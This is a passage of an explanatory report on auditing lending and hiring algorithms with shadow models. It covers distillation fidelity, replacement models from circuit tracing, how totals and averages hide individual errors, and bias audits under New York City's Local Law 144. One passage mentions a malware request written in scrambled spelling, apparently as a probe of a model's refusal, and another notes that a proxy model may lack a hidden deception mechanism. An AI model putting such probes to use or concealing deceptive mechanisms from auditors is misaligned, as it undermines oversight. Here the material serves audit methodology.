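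The students could have failed because they saw the wrong images, or because training never found the solution. Stanton and colleagues tested the second explanation by measuring agreement on the images the student had learned from, for which it had the teacher's answers. In a simplified experiment, again with identical designs, the student did not match the teacher even on these images. The two agreed on 78.95% of them after the usual 300 passes through the data and on 83.3% after 5,000.

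They then started the student's parameters partway between random values and the teacher's. When the starting values were 25% teacher and 75% random, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly, but with 37.5% teacher, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student had the capacity to copy the teacher perfectly, but ordinary training from a random start did not get it there. This remedy is little use to an auditor, since anyone who has the teacher's parameters can run the teacher directly.

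More data also made training harder, which limited its benefit. Adding 50,000 artificial images improved agreement on unseen images but lowered agreement on the training images to 95%. An auditor of a credit model with a few dozen inputs probably faces an easier training problem, as the high fidelity of Liu and Yang's shadows suggests. For large networks, a low agreement score may reflect how the auditor trained the shadow more than how complicated the component is.

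In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues varied how much data the student received. On the 100-category photographs, a student trained on 10% of the images was about 35% accurate when it learned from the correct labels and about 61% accurate when it learned from the teacher's outputs. Agreement with the teacher never reached 100%, but the more a student's agreement exceeded that of a network trained on labels, the more accurate the student tended to be. Stanton and colleagues had found that higher fidelity to the teacher did not always improve accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose revising that conclusion to say that imitation seems to account for most of the benefit, even though it need not be perfect.

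Students gained much less when they saw only the teacher's first choice instead of its probabilities for all the categories. This suggests that an auditor who can obtain the lender's estimates of default risk should need fewer cases to fit a shadow model than one who sees only approvals and rejections.

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) trained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (students) to imitate larger ones (teachers). Distillation improved the smallest students' average scores by up to about 10%. In some simple arithmetic tests, small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher about 90% of the time or more. But higher-scoring students did not reliably agree more with their teachers, and in two of the six mathematics tests, the students that agreed more tended to score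 lower.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared the reasoning that students and teachers wrote before answering. A student's performance had almost no relationship with how closely its reasoning resembled the teacher's. Their main measure of similarity is crude because it counts overlapping words and phrases, but a second measure based on meaning ranked the results almost identically. An auditor shouldn't read a student's written reasoning as an account of how the teacher reached the same answer.

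### Shadows built from a network's internals

An auditor with access to a model's parameters can try to build a shadow that matches the model's internal computation as well as its outputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a way to do this for language models. The method replaces some of the network's internal blocks with a large set of "features", few of which are active at any one time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a country or a word that the model is about to write. The rest of the network, including attention, stays the same. The paper calls the result a replacement model.

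The largest shadow model of an 18-layer language model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, since it included only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a shadow model that differs from the original on half of such prompts can't replace it in an audit.

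Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for each prompt they study. Each version fixes the attention weights at their values for that prompt and adds a correction for every remaining error. It reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because of these corrections.

An exact match of this kind proves little, as the lender's default estimate shows. Suppose the component's estimate for an applicant is 0.12 and the shadow's is 0.10. The auditor adds a correction of 0.02 to the shadow's estimate, and the two agree. If the applicant's income then rises by 1,000, the component's estimate falls to 0.11, which still means referral to staff. The shadow's falls to 0.07, or 0.09 with the correction, which means approval. The correction fixed the shadow's output for the original inputs but not its wrong response to income.

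Ameisen and colleagues test for this problem by making the same change inside the replacement model and the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects have a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The discrepancies grow with each layer, and the sizes of the effects can end up very different. The researchers treat the replacement model as a source of hypotheses, which they check with experiments on the original.

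The replacement model is particularly weak on unusual inputs. When someone asked the original model, in scrambled spelling, to write malware, it refused. Nearly everything active on the scrambled words in that prompt's replacement model was error correction, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. As with the brackets, the replacement model revealed little about behavior that an auditor would especially want explained.

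*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, lists this among the field's open problems and calls it proxy fidelity. Two networks can give the same outputs by different methods, so the proxy and the original may each contain mechanisms the other lacks. In the review's example, researchers who find no mechanism for deception in the proxy have learned only that they did not find one there. A mechanism present only in the original is the more dangerous case for an auditor, because its absence from the shadow model looks like a clean result.

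The review discusses one remedy, the interchange intervention. The auditor runs the original on two inputs, copies an internal value from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes as the proxy predicts. Suppose a proxy for the default estimate contains a value for recent payment trouble. The auditor could copy the original's corresponding value from the run for an applicant with three missed payments into the run for an applicant with none. If the proxy is right, the second estimate should rise by the predicted amount. Each test provides evidence about a mechanism as well as an output, but the auditor still has to choose which pairs of applicants to use.

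Barez and colleagues also propose measuring whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs. The score is the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it. For example, a credit officer could study the lender's shadow model for an hour and then predict the component's decisions for 100 unfamiliar applicants. If the officer did no better than a colleague who had never seen the shadow model, the shadow model's high fidelity would be of little practical use.

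### Several explanations for the same answers

Even a perfect match may be consistent with more than one explanation of the component's behavior. Suppose that in the lender's records, everyone with at least three missed payments also has a credit history shorter than two years, and nobody else does. One shadow model adds 1.2 to the log-odds for the missed payments, while another adds 1.2 for the short history. Both match the component on every past application, so no measure of fidelity on those records can distinguish them. But for a new applicant with three missed payments and a ten-year history, whose estimate would otherwise be 0.10, the first gives 0.27 and the second gives 0.10.

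*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this is a general problem in research on how AI models work. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Several methods for explaining neural networks likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

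The paper treats an explanation as a shadow model and asks for three choices to be explicit: which questions the shadow should answer, which shadows are admissible, and how to measure a wrong answer. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $f(q)$ the system's answer to question $q$, $s(q)$ the shadow's answer and $D$ the size of the difference, the average error is

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(f(q), s(q)\big)\right]$$

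An explanation is identifiable if a single admissible shadow has the smallest error. If several tie, their predictions can differ by any amount on questions outside $\mu$. Sampling more questions from $\mu$ will not break the tie, because the shadows' errors are equal when averaged over all of $\mu$.

Restricting which shadows are admissible can decide between the two. If the lender's design documents show that credit history is not an input, only the first shadow remains. The auditor has to state and defend this restriction as an assumption, because an auditor could shorten the list of admissible shadows until only the favoured one remained. Preferring the simpler shadow would not help here, because both are equally simple.

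The auditor can also test more varied cases. With query access, one invented applicant with three missed payments and a long history is enough to tell the two shadows apart. Removing test cases never helps, because any shadow that matches the component on every case in the full set also matches it on the smaller set. An auditor with more than one good shadow should therefore look for applicants on whom the shadows disagree and submit those to the component, as the search in *Free Lunch in the Forest* did for tree ensembles.

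If the auditor has only past records, they may not include any applicants with both several missed payments and a long credit history. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the data, along with the resulting uncertainty, instead of picking one. For the lender, the auditor would report both shadows and say that the records are not enough to determine how the component treats such applicants.

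## What totals and averages conceal

Two models can produce the same total even if their results differ in every case. A financial auditor can often accept this, because readers of the accounts rely on the total. A lender makes a separate decision about each applicant, so the auditor of a lending pipeline also needs to know how the errors are spread across applicants.

### Why spreadsheet auditors compare totals

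Auditors compare aggregates partly because it takes less work. Ettema and colleagues call comparing the shadow model with the spreadsheet efficient because it normally involves only the key outputs, which are aggregates. In their communications network example, the spreadsheet has a traffic volume for every route, year and scenario, but the auditor compares only three cells, the net present value in each scenario. The company will use those figures to decide whether to invest, so errors that leave them unchanged do little harm, at least until new inputs stop two errors from cancelling out.

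Accountants also work with materiality, the idea that an error matters only if it is large enough to affect someone's use of the accounts. Mair let auditors use materiality to choose which calculations to rebuild, and regarded some rounding differences as insignificant. A company with revenue of 50 million can reasonably ignore an unexplained difference of 200. The same reasoning works badly for decisions about people. If a lender wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000, its accounts hardly change, but that applicant doesn't get the loan.

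### The programmer who collected fractions of pennies

Even in accounting, a correct total can hide a fraud. Mair describes a programmer at a large savings institution who wrote the program that calculated depositors' interest. The program rounded each depositor's interest down to a whole penny and paid the leftover fractions into the programmer's own account. Routine sampling found nothing, because the auditors weren't looking for fractions of pennies and never happened to test the account that received them.

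Suppose the institution has 100,000 accounts and the average leftover is half a cent. The programmer then collects about $500 each time the institution pays interest. The total interest is still exactly right, because the program only moves money between accounts, so checking the total would not reveal the theft. A random sample of 100 accounts has a 0.1% chance of including the programmer's, and every other account is short by less than a penny.

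A shadow program that recalculates the interest on every account would expose the fraud, provided the auditor compares the results account by account. With a tolerance of one cent, the only exception is the programmer's account, which has about $500 too much. Each depositor's loss is only a rounding difference, but an auditor who dismissed all the losses for that reason would miss the theft. If the shadow rounds to the nearest penny, about half the depositors are a penny short and none has a penny too much, whereas ordinary rounding differences should go both ways.

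### How opposite errors cancel

Let $f_i$ be the component's estimate for applicant $i$ and $g_i$ the figure the auditor compares it with. The difference between the two averages is the average of the signed differences:

$$\bar f - \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - g_i)$$

Positive and negative differences therefore cancel. Suppose the invented lender's component underestimates the risk of seasonal workers and slightly overestimates everyone else's:

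| Group | Applicants | True default rate | Component's estimate | Defaults to expect | Defaults the component predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 1,000 | 17% | 8% | 170 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 5% | 6% | 450 | 540 |
| All applicants | 10,000 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 620 | 620 |

The predicted number of defaults is exactly right. But the lender automatically approves all the seasonal workers, whom it would have referred to staff if its estimates had been accurate.

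Outcomes analysis could miss this too. Both estimates fall in the band from 0.05 to 0.10, where the component predicts 620 defaults and the lender observes about 620. Narrower bands would separate the two groups, but only because their estimates differ. If the component gave everyone 6.2%, the auditor would find the problem only by looking at seasonal workers separately.

Taking the absolute value of each difference prevents cancellation:

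$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f_i - g_i| = \frac{1{,}000 \times 9 + 9{,}000 \times 1}{10{,}000} = 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

This measure is zero only if the two figures match for every applicant. But it is still an average, so it would also be 1.8 points if the component were wrong by 90 points for 200 applicants and exactly right for the other 9,800.

An auditor can calculate this measure for two models because both give an estimate for every applicant. The auditor can compare estimates with outcomes only for groups, and errors can cancel within any group.

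### A high R² with a flaw left out

Fidelity scores such as $R^2$ use squared differences, which can't cancel, but a large error for a small group can still disappear into the average. Suppose the component's log-odds have a variance of 2, and that it wrongly subtracts 1 from the log-odds of 8% of applicants. A fitted shadow misses this flaw completely and matches the component everywhere else. Its squared difference is 1 for 8% of applicants and 0 for the rest, so

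$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.08 \times 1^2}{2} = 0.96$$

If an applicant in the affected group should get an estimate of 0.15, the flaw lowers it to 0.06, and the applicant is approved instead of referred to staff. Yet a score of 0.96 is about average for the analyst's shadows in Liu and Yang's stroke experiment, where a language model could find planted flaws of this size by querying the models.

If the shadow misses an error of size $\delta$ in the component's log-odds for a share $q$ of cases, and those log-odds have variance $V$, the shadow's $R^2$ is $1 - q\delta^2/V$. With $V = 2$, missing an error of 3 for 1% of applicants gives an $R^2$ of 0.955. The component would then estimate a default risk below 5% for people who have an even chance of defaulting, and the auditor would see almost the same $R^2$ as without the error.

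Fitting the shadow more closely can make it less accurate for most applicants. If the shadow lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.08 to match the component's average, $R^2$ rises from 0.960 to 0.963, but the shadow becomes slightly wrong for the 92% of applicants it used to match perfectly, and it still doesn't reproduce the flaw.

### Impact ratios under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and those audits center on aggregates. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may not use such a tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in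 the world to require the publication of bias audits for commercial algorithms.

The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects $k_a$ of the $n_a$ applicants in group $a$, the group's selection rate is $s_a = k_a/n_a$, and its impact ratio is

$$r_a = \frac{s_a}{\max_b s_b}$$

where the denominator is the selection rate of the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires the audit to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

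The formula uses only the numbers of applicants and selections in each group. Shuffling the tool's decisions among the men and, separately, among the women therefore leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is the same whether the tool selects the 50 best-qualified men or the 50 least qualified. There are about $10^{57}$ ways to select 50 of the men and 40 of the women, and all of them give a ratio of 0.8.

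A shadow model could therefore reproduce the impact ratio while contradicting most of the tool's decisions. Suppose it selects the 50 men and 40 of the 60 women whom the tool rejected. The ratio is again 0.8, but the two models agree on only 20 of the 200 applicants, the women neither selects.

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. That cutoff may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 applicants are 16 men and 4 women. The reported ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

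### Ratios pooled across jobs

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and kinds of job. Gerchick and colleagues point out that an employer can rely on an audit containing little or no data from its own use of the tool. Pooling allows opposite disparities to cancel, as in this invented example:

| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
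| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71, for group A |
| Finance | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71, for group B |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), found this problem in 4 million real applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Models from one vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applicants by scoring how they played online games. With all positions together, every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8, in line with an earlier study by the vendor's researchers.

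The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the positions they could test, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

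Grouping positions by occupation did not reveal most of this. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8 at that level. In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Bana compares the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. US discrimination guidelines assess each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors of hiring algorithms do the same. They note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and separate ratios.

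Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from either group and another accepts 20%. If 80 of group A's 100 applicants apply for the first job, 80 of group B's 100 apply for the second, and the rest apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 68% for A and 32% for B. The ratio of these rates is 0.47, although both groups have the same chance at each job.

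### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Missing information was the most common problem, with 83% of the audits lacking the race or sex of some applicants. Cen and Alur explain that the city's rules do not let auditors infer these details, so anyone who does not report them is left out of the calculation.

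To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the applicants with missing data to one group at a time. If $x$ applicants are missing from the calculation, that group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{k_a}{n_a + x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k_a + x}{n_a + x}$$

If there were 50 applicants of unknown sex in addition to the 100 women of whom the tool selected 40, and all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be anything from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 were selected. The men's rate was 50%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

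Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random number generator to produce the scores, so the ratios calculated from those scores contain no information about the tool.

### Enforcement of the law

Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. The other companies may not be breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. As a result, an outsider can't tell a company that ignores the law from one that is exempt, a problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title.

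The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

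Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits with fewer mistakes, but it would not change what the audits measure. An employer could still comply fully while publishing an impact ratio of 0.5.

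### The case for group ratios

Despite these weaknesses, an impact ratio can reveal a disparity that no single case shows. A woman whom a tool rejects can't tell from her own application whether it rejects women more often than men. Comparing the tool with a perfect shadow model wouldn't reveal this either, because both would have the same impact ratio. The ratio is also easy to calculate, since it requires no access to the model and no agreement on who deserved the job.

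In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, defends the legal principle behind such tests. Burrows argues that the standard for any screening method under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this standard is one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring to account. A low ratio gives an investigator a reason to check whether a particular tool meets it. The federal government is moving away from this principle. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2025 executive order against this kind of liability, whose effect on employment policy was still unclear when they wrote.

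The ratio works best when it covers the whole hiring process. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules do not specify whether an audit should cover only the tool or the entire process. If women have an impact ratio of 0.90 at the screening stage and 0.85 at the interview stage, each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.77, which fails. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment for this reason.

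### Comparing cases, subgroups and decisions

When the auditor has two models to compare, other measures can reveal what the averages hide. Suppose a second model gives the lender's seasonal workers and other applicants their true default rates. The auditor would get these results from the 10,000 applications:

| Comparison with the component | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference in predicted defaults | 0 |
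| Average absolute difference | 1.8 points |
| Applicants with a difference above 5 points | 1,000 |
| Largest difference | 9 points |
| Average difference for seasonal workers | 9 points |
| Applicants who would get a different decision | 1,000 |

The number of exceptions depends on the tolerance the auditor sets beforehand. The table uses 5 points, but 10 points would give no exceptions and half a point would give 10,000. The quality of the shadow also limits the choice. Liu and Yang's language model produced shadows with an average error of 0.126 in log-odds, or about 1.2 points at an estimate of 0.10, so a tolerance of half a point would mostly pick up the shadow's own errors. Computing the differences takes almost no time, but explaining 1,000 exceptions at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, unless the auditor finds a common cause early.

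Sorting the cases by the size of the difference and reading the top 50 would take about a day. At the savings institution, sorting would have put the programmer's account first. In a lending file, the top 50 may be odd cases, such as applicants whose income somebody typed with an extra zero, while the seasonal workers rank just below them. The auditor should therefore look at the whole distribution as well as the extremes.

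A search through subgroups would find the seasonal workers directly if the file records who they are, but there are many subgroups to test. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,160 groups when the auditor uses up to three at a time. Even if the component were accurate for all of them, comparing each group's estimates with its outcomes at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 58 false alarms.

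Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this problem, across hundreds of positions, by using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of $m$ tests, meaning the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

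and reports the first $k$ results. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported results to at most 5%, under standard assumptions about how the tests are related. It reduced the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in practice, since a regulator can choose to investigate only the suspicious positions.

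The correction also makes real problems in small groups harder to detect. With 1,000 seasonal workers, 170 defaults where the component predicted 80 would remain significant after any reasonable correction. With only 30 seasonal workers, the same error would produce about five defaults where the component predicted two or three. Chance alone would produce five or more about 9% of the time, so the result would not be significant even without a correction. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and expect their results to understate the total adverse impact partly for that reason.

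The auditor can also count how many decisions would change. This weights errors by their effect on applicants, so a small error matters only near a threshold. But the count depends on the thresholds, and employers who use the same hiring tool often set different ones. The auditor has to repeat the comparison for each threshold in use, and again whenever one changes. The count also ignores errors that don't cross a threshold. An applicant with a true risk of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.09 gets the loan either way, but would pay too much if the lender started to base its interest rates on the estimates.
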